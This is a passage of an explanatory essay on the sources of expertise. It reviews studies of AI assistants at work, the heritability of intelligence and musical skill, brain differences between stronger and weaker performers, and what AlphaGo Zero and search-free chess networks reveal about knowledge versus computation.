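Companies can also supply knowledge that their workers lack. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past conversations which responses tended to work, and it suggested replies during live chats. Agents who had it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved by around 30%, while the most experienced and skilled gained little speed and lost a little quality.

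The assistant seems to have passed on what good agents knew. With its help, agents with two months' experience performed as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience, and weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Nobody's general ability had changed, so much of the original gap must have come from knowledge that the assistant could supply.

Studies have found mixed results on whether AI helps experienced programmers more than less experienced ones. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies. An AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26%, and the less experienced developers gained more. But *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found that among programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, the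 less experienced used AI for more of their code, yet only the experienced became more productive.

In a trial at METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks on software they had worked on for years, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and have improved greatly since. METR's follow-up in 2026 suggested that AI now speeds developers up, but the size of the effect was hard to measure because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

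The results may differ because some tasks require more from the user than others. A support agent can often send a good AI suggestion unchanged, so a beginner gets most of the benefit. A programmer who asks AI for a large change has to describe it properly and notice when the result is wrong, which takes knowledge a beginner lacks. The maintainers in METR's trial already had the knowledge the tools could offer, as well as knowledge of their software that the tools lacked.

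People who rely on an AI's knowledge may or may not learn it themselves. When the support assistant went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found less encouraging results when 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

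## How heritable are ability and expertise, and what does that show?

Identical twins tend to have more similar IQs than fraternal twins. Researchers use this difference to estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. If the heritability of chess skill among Norwegian adults were 40%, genetic differences would account for 40% of the variance in skill among those adults. Heritability describes differences between people and can't be calculated for one person, so this would not mean that 40% of Magnus Carlsen's skill is genetic.

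### From twins to a percentage

Identical twins have essentially the same DNA. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. The standard method divides the variance in a trait into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part due to genes, C is the part due to surroundings that both twins share, such as their home, and E is everything else, including accidents, separate friends and errors in the test. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have all of C but only half of A:

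identical twins' correlation = A + C

fraternal twins' correlation = A/2 + C

Subtracting one from the other leaves A/2, so doubling the difference gives the heritability. If identical twins correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins at 0.5, then

A = 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6.

C is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and E is the remaining 0.2. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* reports real averages of 0.86 and 0.60 for general ability, so its heritability is about 50%.

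Doubling the difference also doubles any error in it. The method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. If parents treated identical twins more alike, and this raised their correlation by 0.05, the estimate would be ten percentage points too high. The method also assumes that twins don't influence each other, that parents don't choose partners who resemble them, and that the effects of different genes add together.

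In *Missing Heritability* (2025), Scott Alexander reviews the evidence on the assumptions behind twin studies and thinks they mostly hold. When parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical, the twins' similarity matches their true type, not what their parents believe. Most identical twins share a placenta, but this seems to inflate heritability estimates by 3% at most. When people choose partners like themselves, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, which makes heritability estimates too low. Correcting for this raises the estimated heritability of educational attainment (how far people get in school) from about 40% to 50%.

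Identical twins raised apart can help separate the effects of genes and upbringing, because they share their genes but grew up in different homes. The best-known study of such twins, from Minnesota, concluded in 1990 that genes strongly affect IQ. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, objects that its researchers left out the IQ correlation for fraternal twins raised apart. When they later published nearly complete figures, the correlations for identical and fraternal twins did not differ significantly. The samples were small because such twins are rare, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it is still weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

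### Heritability rises with age

Plomin and Deary, in *Genetics and intelligence differences*, put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy, 40% in adolescence and 60% in adulthood, and perhaps 80% later in life. *Longitudinal genetic studies of cognitive characteristics* reports a study of 11,000 pairs of twins that found 41% at age 9, 55% at 12 and 66% at 17. The estimates for adolescents differ a good deal, but both sets rise with age.

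A likely reason that heritability rises with age, even as experience accumulates, is that children gain more control over how they spend their time. A child who finds reading slightly easier than other children will borrow more books and choose harder courses, so the effect of a small genetic difference grows.

*The genetics of specific cognitive abilities*, a review of narrower abilities such as processing speed and short-term memory, found that their average heritability peaks at 60% in middle childhood and falls to 46% in adulthood. The rise in heritability seen for general ability may therefore not apply to the particular abilities a profession needs.

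### The missing heritability

Geneticists can now look for the DNA differences behind a trait. In a genome-wide association study, they test a huge number of common variants for links with the trait, then add up the tiny effects into a polygenic score for each person. Twin studies had led them to expect genes to explain about 40% of the variance in educational attainment, but the first scores explained only 2%. This gap became known as the missing heritability. Alexander says that increasing the sample from 1 million to 3 million people raised the share explained only from 12% to 14%.

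Either the twin estimates are too high, or the association studies miss genes that matter. The obvious candidates were rare variants, which ordinary genetic tests mostly don't measure. Some definitions count a variant as rare if fewer than 1% of people carry it.

In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (*Nature*, 2026; online November 2025), Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues tested this with the whole genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a database of British volunteers. Their analysis included 40 million genetic variants. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more DNA than others by chance. If these pairs are also slightly more alike in height, researchers can estimate height's heritability from the strength of that relationship, without finding the individual genes. The team separately estimated heritability from 171,446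 pairs of relatives in the same database, to see how much of the family resemblance the measured DNA could account for.

Across 34 traits, the DNA estimate of heritability averaged 88% of the family estimate, and rare variants accounted for 20 of those 88 percentage points. For fluid intelligence, which the volunteers' short reasoning test was meant to measure, the DNA estimate was 33% and the family estimate was 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

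### Both sides declare victory

People who believe in high heritability took this as proof that the missing genes exist and that earlier studies had simply not measured them. As Alexander explains in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, they also have an answer to the low figures for intelligence. The Biobank test was short, and earlier studies put its reliability at only 0.61. Dividing by the reliability corrects for random errors:

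0.33 / 0.61 ≈ 0.54

The same correction raises the family estimate from 41% to about 66%, which is close to the usual twin figure for adults.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev draws the opposite conclusion in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*. The DNA estimate comes close to the family estimate, but the family estimate is low. Gusev compares three DNA-based methods, used on people from Iceland, customers of the testing company 23andMe and the Biobank volunteers. Each gave an average heritability of around 30%, while twin studies of similar traits give 50–60%. He concludes that twin studies give roughly double the true figure.

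Gusev adds that even the Biobank figures may be too high for intelligence and education. A variant that is common in a prosperous part of Britain will be correlated with staying in school, even if it has no effect on it. Before adjustment for ancestry or geography, the DNA estimates for these two traits were between 48% and 61%. They fell to 40–43% when Wainschtein and colleagues adjusted for ancestry, and to 32–34% when they also adjusted in detail for where people were born. The same adjustments hardly changed the estimate for height. Nobody knows whether they remove all of the bias, or whether they also remove some real genetic effects.

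Both arguments have gaps. A poor reasoning test can't explain why the Biobank's family estimates for physical traits are also well below twin estimates. But social explanations don't easily account for the gap in physical traits either. Twin studies put the heritability of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, at about 55%, and the Icelandic data put it at less than half that. Alexander points out that people don't choose spouses for their kidney function. Gusev's average of 30% also comes mostly from physical traits, so it can't be assumed to apply to intelligence.

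### Brothers and sisters

Comparing siblings removes much of the confusion between the effects of genes and surroundings. Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) explain in *Social-Science Genomics* that a parent has two copies of each position in the genome and passes on one of them, each with equal probability. Which sibling gets which copy therefore doesn't depend on the family's income or region, or on how the parents behave. Suppose a gene makes parents read to their children, and the reading raises the children's IQ. The gene will then be linked with high IQ across the population, even if it has no direct effect on the children who inherit it. Comparing siblings leaves this effect out because they have the same parents.

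Siblings share half of their variable DNA on average, but one pair might share 40% and another 60%. Researchers can estimate heritability from how much more alike siblings are when they share more DNA. The method needs enormous samples because most pairs are close to 50%. Markel and colleagues (2025) combined six datasets to apply it to cognitive performance and education. The table compares their results, as Alexander reports them, with the others.

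| Method | Cognitive ability | Educational attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | about 60% in adults | about 40% |
| Relatives in the UK Biobank (Wainschtein and colleagues) | 41% | 41% |
| DNA of unrelated people in the UK Biobank (Wainschtein and colleagues) | 33% | 35% |
| Siblings who share more or less DNA | 75% (± 20) | 8% (± 9) |

The margins in the last row appear to be standard errors, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about twice as far on each side. The true figure for cognitive ability could then be anywhere from 40% to nearly 100%. The education figure is low even allowing for the margin. Other sibling studies of education have found 40% in Iceland, 14% in Britain and −10% in Mexico City. Heritability can't be negative, so the Mexico City result must be mostly noise. But some of the variation between studies may be real, because schooling depends on scholarships, school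 policies and the job market, which differ between countries.

Researchers can also test whether polygenic scores predict differences between siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) used a new score for general ability and found that its effect within families was about 88% as large as its effect in the population. In an earlier post, *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?*, Gusev had estimated that 65% of the genetic signal for cognitive performance was confounded, compared with about 10% for height. The 88% figure describes the strength of a single score and the 65% figure describes variance in the estimated effects of many variants, so they aren't directly comparable, but the first gives much more reason to trust the genetic results than the second.

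As of 2026, then, the heritability of adult cognitive ability is probably somewhere between one third and two thirds. This is a wide range, but it makes less difference to the size of genetic effects than one might think. Heritability is a share of variance, so the SD of the genetic part is the square root of the heritability times the total SD. On the IQ scale, which has an SD of 15, a heritability of one third gives

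15 × √0.33 ≈ 8.6 points,

and a heritability of two thirds gives about 12.2. In either case genetic differences have a substantial effect on IQ, and in either case two people with the same genetic score can still differ a lot.

### Musicians who are twins

Sternberg's suggestion that able people practise more is easier to test in identical twins than in ordinary samples, where talent, family and hours of practice vary together. In *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (2014), Mosing, Madison and colleagues asked 10,500 Swedish twins how much they had practised music and gave them a listening test. The amount of practice was 40% to 70% heritable. People who had practised more did better on the test, but mostly because the same genetic differences were associated with both practice and ability. When one identical twin had practised more than the other, the two scored equally well.

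*Why Is an Early Start of Training Related to Musical Skills in Adulthood?* found that an early start made no difference within pairs of identical twins either. These results support Sternberg, because if practice caused the better scores, the twin who practiced more should have scored higher.

But the test involved only listening, not playing an instrument. In its three parts, people said whether the second of two tones was higher or lower, picked out the note that had changed when a short melody was repeated, and decided whether two rhythms were the same. A violinist needs a good ear, but also needs to read music, move the bow and remember a concerto, none of which the test covers. The results therefore don't show that a twin who had never touched a violin could play as well as one who had practised for 10,000 hours.

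The scores have some connection to real music. They explain 19% of the variance in people's musical achievements and 13% in how precisely people can keep time, according to *Testing the Deliberate Practice Theory* (Mosing, Verweij and colleagues, 2024). Keeping time is something people do rather than hear, and a related study found that the more practised twin was no better at it either.

Faulty memories could also hide a benefit of practice. Identical twins' reports of their lifetime practice correlate at about 0.66. If the reports have a reliability of 0.8 and the twins' errors are independent, the share of the reported difference between twins that is real is

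(0.8 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.41.

A true effect of practice would then look about 60% smaller within pairs than it is. A modest benefit might disappear completely, but a larger one probably wouldn't in a sample this large.

### Does practice make genes matter less?

Ericsson expected genetic differences to lose their influence as people practise. Mosing, Verweij and colleagues tested this on 6,471 of the Swedish twins and found a heritability of 50% for the listening test. Scores varied less among people who had practised more, but only the non-genetic variance clearly fell. The genetic variance stayed about the same, so its share tended to rise. For example, if genetic and other causes each contribute 0.5 to the variance, and practice cuts the contribution of other causes to 0.3, heritability rises from 50% to about 63% (0.5/0.8).

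The researchers think the variance could have fallen because people with little aptitude gave up, leaving a more uniform group among those with many hours of practice. If so, practice need not have changed anyone's ability.

Ericsson and Harwell object that hardly any of the Swedish twins were professional musicians, so the results may not apply to experts. They also reanalysed a study of high-school twins by Hambrick and Tucker-Drob. It had found that musical accomplishment was 40% heritable in twins who practised and not heritable in those who didn't, but even a good rating in a school competition counted as an accomplishment. When Ericsson and Harwell counted only achievements comparable to a place at the Berlin academy, the genetic effect was no longer significant. Their criticism of what the study measured is fair, but very few twins can have reached that standard, so even a large genetic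 effect might not be significant. Twin studies have not yet shown how heritable expert performance is.

The original study had a stranger problem. Of the 269 people who reported a musical accomplishment, 50 said they had never practised.

### Giving every twin the same training

In the music studies, people chose how much to practise. Fox, Hershberger and Bouchard (1996) removed that choice by training twins who had grown up apart to keep a stylus on a rotating target in the laboratory. Everyone improved, and the rate of learning was partly heritable. Performance was highly heritable at the start and became more so over three days. Mosing and colleagues caution that there were only 64 identical and 32 fraternal pairs, and that the fraternal twins' correlations were inconsistent from trial to trial.

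Williams and Gross (1980), in *Heritability of Motor Skill*, found something similar when 63 pairs of twins practised balancing on an unstable platform for six days. Heritability was low in the early trials and then settled at about 65%.

Equal training is probably part of the reason. At first, someone who has skateboarded for years will balance better than someone who hasn't. After several days of the same practice, that earlier experience matters less, and the remaining differences between people are more likely to reflect genes. People practised these simple physical tasks for only days, so the results can't show what would happen after ten years of chess or medicine. But they are direct evidence against the idea that practice soon makes people equal. They are also better evidence than the school software gave that learning rates differ for reasons other than past experience.

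### Why a high figure doesn't settle the question

Genes can raise skill by making people practise more. Suppose that genetic differences explain half of the variance in practice hours, that hours explain a quarter of the variance in skill, and that everyone learns at the same rate. Genes would still explain 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5% of the variance in skill. A twin study would count that 12.5% as genetic, even though it came entirely from differences in practice and would disappear if everyone practised equally.

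Talent and practice may also multiply each other's effects. *Gene-environment interaction in expertise acquisition*, another study of Swedish twins, found that practice was more strongly linked to musical achievement in people whose DNA predicted higher cognitive ability. The result was weaker among those who played music, and participants again reported their own practice hours. If the finding is right, it makes little sense to divide musical skill into a genetic share and a practice share, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

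A heritability estimate also holds only for one population and its surroundings. If genetic differences contribute a variance of 1 and differences in schooling contribute 3, heritability is 25%. If the government then gives every child a good school, and the variance from schooling falls to 0.5, heritability rises to 67%, even though no gene has changed and most children have learned more. An older twin study shows how much circumstances can matter. According to *The genetic basis of music ability*, genes explained 38% of the variance in whether young men performed music outside school, and shared surroundings explained 18%. Among young women, genes explained 10% and shared surroundings 63%, probably because the women's opportunities depended more on their families.

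Heritability measures how much of the variation within a group is due to genetic differences. If every expert in a field had practiced for exactly 10,000 hours, the heritability of skill among them could be 100%, even if practice produced the whole gap between them and novices. Mosing, whose work did much to challenge Ericsson, said in Live Science's *Is Musical Talent Rooted in Genes?* that people should not see innate ability as deterministic.

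Some genes affect skill through interests or persistence, and a brain injury or a chance event in the womb can change the brain without changing any gene. So a heritability of 60% for IQ does not mean that 60% of the variation in IQ comes from some people having better brains than others. Researchers have to compare brains directly to measure that share.

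## What differs between the brains of stronger and weaker performers?

From the 1830s, scientists in Europe and Russia collected and dissected the brains of other scientists and artists to look for the source of their talent. They didn't find much, according to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, a 2019 review. Researchers can now scan thousands of living people instead.

Brains might differ in size and number of neurons, in organisation (how their parts connect and how fast signals travel), or in faults (damage from mutations, illness or accidents). If larger brains are much cleverer, adding more of the same components should help to build a better mind. If organisation matters most, someone has to discover the right design. If clever people mainly have fewer faults, studying them shows how well an intact brain works, but not how to improve on it.

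### Size

In 1991, the first study to measure living brains with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence, but it had only 40 participants. The estimates fell as samples grew. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined results from more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people, the same as in Pietschnig's 2015 meta-analysis. They then repeated the analysis in 432 ways that a reasonable researcher might have chosen, such as including only adults or only the best intelligence tests. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

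A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume explains about 6% of the variance in IQ. People whose brains are one SD larger than average score about 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points above average.

Researchers are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, which can inflate a meta-analysis. In the data from 2015, the average correlation was 0.30 in published studies and 0.17 in unpublished ones. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided this problem by registering their analysis in advance and using 13,608 volunteers from the UK Biobank. They also controlled for height, sex, age and ancestry, since tall people have larger brains and score slightly better on intelligence tests.

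In the Biobank data, the correlation between brain volume and cognitive test scores was 0.19. The test has only 13 questions and lasts two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.25. Brain volume explained about 2.1% of the variance in scores beyond what the other factors explained. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two IQ points.

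Brain size alone doesn't determine test scores. Men's brains are considerably larger than women's, but Nave and colleagues found only small sex differences in test scores. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, suggests that other features of brain structure and connectivity make up for the difference in size.

The link between brain size and intelligence could also come from something else, such as good nutrition in wealthier families, so researchers have compared siblings. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* reported no link in 36 pairs of siblings, but a sample that small would usually miss a correlation of 0.2. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples and found that, within families, intelligence correlated at 0.18 with brain volume in a sample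 of 1,022 people and at 0.19 with head circumference in another of 2,698.

Siblings can still differ in illnesses or experiences, so these results don't prove that larger brains cause higher intelligence. Genetic data offer another test. If brain size affects intelligence, any gene variant that enlarges the brain should also raise IQ a little. But a variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, because it could, for example, improve the connections between neurons instead.

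Lee and Morris (2025) describe data that fit this prediction. All 24 of the variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 62% affected brain volume in the same direction, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal. However, the pattern weakens when larger studies add more variants, so they suggest that brain volume may be a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain important regions.

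The effect of brain size on IQ is real but small. Even people whose brains are two standard deviations larger than average, roughly the top 2%, would score only about seven IQ points above the mean. And an adult's brain doesn't grow noticeably while they learn chess, so size can't explain how someone goes from novice to master. It could only affect how quickly they learn or how good they eventually become.

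### Speed and wiring

People with higher intelligence scores tend to react faster. Deary, Der and Ford (2001), in *Reaction times and intelligence differences*, tested 900 Scots in their fifties. Intelligence correlated at −0.31 with the time people took to press a button when a signal appeared, and at −0.49 when they had to choose between four buttons. (The correlations are negative because a shorter time is better.)

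Reaction time is only a rough guide to how fast signals travel through the brain. Choosing between four buttons also requires attention and remembering which button goes with which signal, which may be why the link is stronger for that task. Speed may also be largely unrelated to brain size. In the Biobank, brain volume had almost no correlation with reaction time (−0.02), though the reaction time test was fairly unreliable.

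Researchers often study the brain's wiring with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They call two regions functionally connected if activity in both rises and falls together. Many papers have linked such connections to intelligence, but the typical brain-imaging study has only about 25 participants.

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, showed that small samples can give very misleading correlations between brain differences and behavior. They used three datasets with a total of about 50,000 people, and drew small samples from the larger ones to see what a typical study would have found. With 25 people, chance could move a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two samples could lead to opposite conclusions about the same link.

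The strongest replicated correlation between a single brain feature and a psychological measure was only 0.16. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size can detect a true correlation of 0.16 only by overestimating it at least 2.5 times. If journals mostly publish significant results, many of the correlations they publish from such small studies will be exaggerated.

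Predictions improve when they use the whole pattern of brain connections. When Marek and colleagues trained a program to combine many connections, its predictions correlated at up to 0.39 with the scores of people outside the training data. Vieira, Pamplona and colleagues (2022), in *On the prediction of human intelligence from neuroimaging*, reviewed 37 studies of this kind. Among those using functional MRI from the Human Connectome Project, a large American dataset, the average correlation was 0.42 for general intelligence and 0.15 for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They attribute the difference to better measurement of general intelligence. They also warn that many studies in the field used small samples or failed to control for other factors.

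The table compares these results with those for brain structure, including local measurements from 38,379 people in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*.

| What researchers measured | Correlation with ability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Total brain volume (Pietschnig and colleagues) | 0.24 | 6% |
| Structure at one point on the cortex, the brain's outer layer (*Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*) | up to 0.17 | 3% |
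| The best single brain feature (Marek and colleagues) | 0.16 | 3% |
| Functional MRI, predicting fluid intelligence (Vieira and colleagues) | 0.15 | 2% |
| Functional MRI, predicting general intelligence (Vieira and colleagues) | 0.42 | 18% |

The share explained by the brain's connections may be higher still. *A Bayesian Regularized and Annotation-Informed Integrative Analysis of Cognition (BRAINIAC)* estimated that all the functional connections in children's brains together account for 37% of the variance in crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. One network of regions contributed more than its share, but most of the 37% was spread widely across the brain, so there is probably no single circuit that makes people clever.

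These figures also don't show what the useful wiring does. Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024) complain in *Choosing explanation over performance* that most such studies predict people's ability without explaining much about the processes behind it. It is also unclear whether the wiring causes the ability or the other way round. Marek and colleagues' 0.39 was for crystallised intelligence, and a child who has read a lot may have different connections because of the reading.

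### Broken parts

Even large differences between brains might not help much in designing a better one. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard of rocket cars that look almost identical, though some can drive at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. Someone building their own car might wrongly conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best ones.

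But a rocket car may be slow only because its fuel tank is broken. It already contains nearly all the design work behind the fast ones, so fixing it might take an afternoon, whereas turning the first crude car into a rocket car could take two centuries. Barnett's early view that people learn at similar rates, apart from "broken parts", also treats human brains as copies of one design with different damage.

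Harmful mutations could be the broken parts. A person's mutation load is all the harmful genetic variants they carry, most of which have small effects. New ones appear in every generation, and natural selection slowly removes them because people who carry more of them have slightly fewer children. In a simple model, the two processes balance when

average load = new harmful mutations per person / reduction in number of children per mutation.

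Suppose each child has one new harmful mutation, and each mutation reduces the number of children a person has by 1%. The average person then carries 1/0.01 = 100 harmful mutations. Chance makes the number vary between people, with an SD of about 10.

Suppose each mutation also cuts a person's mental output by 2%. Someone with 80 mutations would then produce about 2.2 times as much as someone with 120 (1/0.98^40), although both brains follow the same design. Grace's point is that this gap doesn't depend on how hard it would be to improve the design. A person with no harmful mutations would produce 7.5 times as much as the average person. Removing mutations could therefore raise human output well beyond that of anyone alive today, but it wouldn't help an engineer who doesn't have the design yet.

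Grace allows that the human range would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement. A commenter suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of an existing design. Grace replied that the best current AI is by definition the best that anyone has built. It would be strange if developers had a much better design but had only built broken versions of it.

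### Do mutations explain differences in intelligence?

There is good evidence that harmful mutations cause some of the differences in intelligence between people. Ganna, Genovese and colleagues (2016) studied extremely rare mutations that damage genes in which people can rarely tolerate damage. In the general population, people with more of these mutations had spent fewer years in education, especially when the mutations were in genes that are very active in the brain.

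Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2016) looked at the other end of the range, comparing 1,409 people with IQs above about 170 with 3,253 people from the general population. They found no individual genetic variant that was reliably associated with very high intelligence. But fewer rare variants than chance would predict seemed to favour it, as one would expect if such variants usually do more harm than good.

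Mutation load probably isn't the whole explanation. Ganna and colleagues found that rare damaging mutations explained less of the variance in education than common variants did. Rare variants also contributed much less than common ones in Wainschtein and colleagues' whole-genome study. Natural selection would probably have kept a seriously harmful variant rare, so common variants are more likely to be harmless differences, or to help in some ways and hurt in others. However, a slightly harmful variant can still become common by chance.

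Older fathers pass on more new mutations, so their children should have slightly lower IQs if these mutations affect intelligence. Arslan, Penke and colleagues (2014) tested this in families from Minnesota and found no reliable effect of the father's age once they took the parents' IQs into account.

This is weaker evidence against mutation load than it seems. In the example above, 99 of the average person's 100 harmful mutations are inherited and only one is new. If having a much older father raised the number of new ones from 1 to 1.5, the child's total load would rise by only one twentieth of an SD. The study could easily have missed the effect of such a small change.

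Faults don't have to be genetic either. *Differences in birthweight between twins predict later intelligence test scores* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the twin who was heavier at birth tended to perform better cognitively in childhood and early adulthood. This points to conditions in the womb, which can differ even between identical twins.

So faults seem to be one cause of the spread in intelligence, but nobody has shown that they are the main cause. Grace's argument depends only on the claim that faults could plausibly produce a wide range of intelligence by themselves.

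### Practice changes the brain

To get a full licence, London taxi drivers have to memorise the layout of about 25,000 streets, which usually takes three or four years. Brain scans have shown that experienced drivers have more grey matter at the back of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation. The job may have changed their brains, or people with that kind of brain may make good taxi drivers.

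In *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned 79 trainee taxi drivers before and after training. At the start, the trainees' brains did not differ noticeably from those of 31 other men, nor did the brains of the 39 trainees who later qualified differ noticeably from those of the trainees who failed. Several years later, grey matter had increased in the back of the hippocampus in those who qualified, but not in the others. This suggests that the difference developed during training.

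Those who qualified had also trained for about twice as many hours a week. Their brains may have been more adaptable to begin with, in a way the first scan couldn't detect, but the visible difference between qualified drivers and everyone else appeared only after the training.

Practice can also change how brain regions are connected, and much faster. Dresler, Shirer and colleagues (2017), in *Mnemonic Training Reshapes Brain Networks to Support Superior Memory*, compared 23 of the world's best competitive memorisers with ordinary people and found differences in these connections. They then taught some beginners the competitors' main technique, imagining the items to be remembered at places along a familiar route.

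After six weeks of training for half an hour a day, the beginners could remember about 35 more words from a list of 72. A group that did a different kind of memory training gained about 11 words, and a group with no training gained about 7. The first group's brain connections had also become more like the champions'. A researcher who had scanned only the champions might have concluded that they were born with unusual connections.

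*Same Genes, Different Brains* (de Manzano and Ullén, 2018) compared nine pairs of identical twins in which one twin played the piano and the other played little or not at all. The pianists had a thicker cortex in areas of the left hemisphere involved in hearing and movement, and better-developed connections between the relevant regions. Genes can't explain such differences between identical twins.

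Comparing people with their own twins, or with themselves before training, removes much of the variation that makes small studies unreliable. A study of nine pairs can therefore be useful, though nine would be far too few for an ordinary comparison of brains and abilities. Marek and colleagues recommend designs that follow the same people over time or deliberately change something, for much the same reason.

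In the Swedish research on music, identical twins who had practised more than their co-twins did no better on listening tests, but practice seems to have changed these pianists' brains. Perhaps the changes help with skills the tests didn't measure.

An unusual connection or a thick patch of cortex in an expert's brain may well be the result of practice. Practice is much less likely to explain the link between intelligence and overall brain size, because the brain is nearly full size by age ten, before most people start training for a profession.

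## What happens when knowledge, training and computation are varied separately in machines?

Researchers can rarely vary the possible causes of skill separately in people, but they can come close with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers can train networks of different sizes on the same games, or give one trained network more or less computation for each move.

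The comparison with people is loose. A network's size resembles brain size, but a bigger network also has more room for knowledge, because its parameters hold everything it has learned. Training resembles practice, but a network starts from random numbers, so training also has to do some of what evolution did for people. The patterns stored in the parameters resemble knowledge such as a master's chunks, though they are much harder to pick out and count. Computation during use resembles thinking time, although a program may examine thousands of positions while a person considers a few.

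### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. That version had learned partly from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules.

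AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program searches ahead by simulating 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It runs more simulations for moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The search usually finds much better moves than the network alone.

The program plays against itself in this way, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

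(z − v)² − π · log p.

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and π is the set of move probabilities from the search. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the second shrinks as the network's own move probabilities get closer to π. (A third term, left out here, discourages very large parameters.) In effect, training turns the results of search into knowledge stored in the network. The better network then improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to copy.

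| Training time | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | Plays like a human beginner, mostly trying to capture stones |
| 19 hours | Shows the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive |
| 24 hours | Already stronger than a network of the same design that learned from human games |
| 36 hours | Overtakes the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 72 hours (4.9 million games) | Beats that version 100–0 |
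| 40 days (29 million games, larger network) | Rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol |

The network that learned from human games played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, and it remained better at predicting human professionals' moves. But AlphaGo Zero, which had the same design and learned without human games, became the stronger player.

Silver and colleagues also varied the design while keeping the experience fixed, by training four networks on the same set of games. Switching to a newer type of network raised the program's rating by over 600 points, and combining the separate networks for predicting moves and winners into one added about 600 more. Part of the second gain came from faster computation. So systems with identical experience can differ greatly in skill because of how they are organised, though this doesn't show that human brains differ as much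 as these designs did.

Without search, the 40-day network was rated 3,055, which is 2,130 points lower than with search. That is only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which gives the network an expected score of about 0.37 per game against that version. Stored patterns alone were therefore enough for very strong play. The full rating can't be divided into 2,130 points from search and the rest from knowledge, because the search uses the network to choose which moves to examine, and the network learned those moves by copying earlier searches.

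### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a program can play chess from stored patterns, without searching ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained networks to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the program picks the legal move that the network rates highest.

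The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

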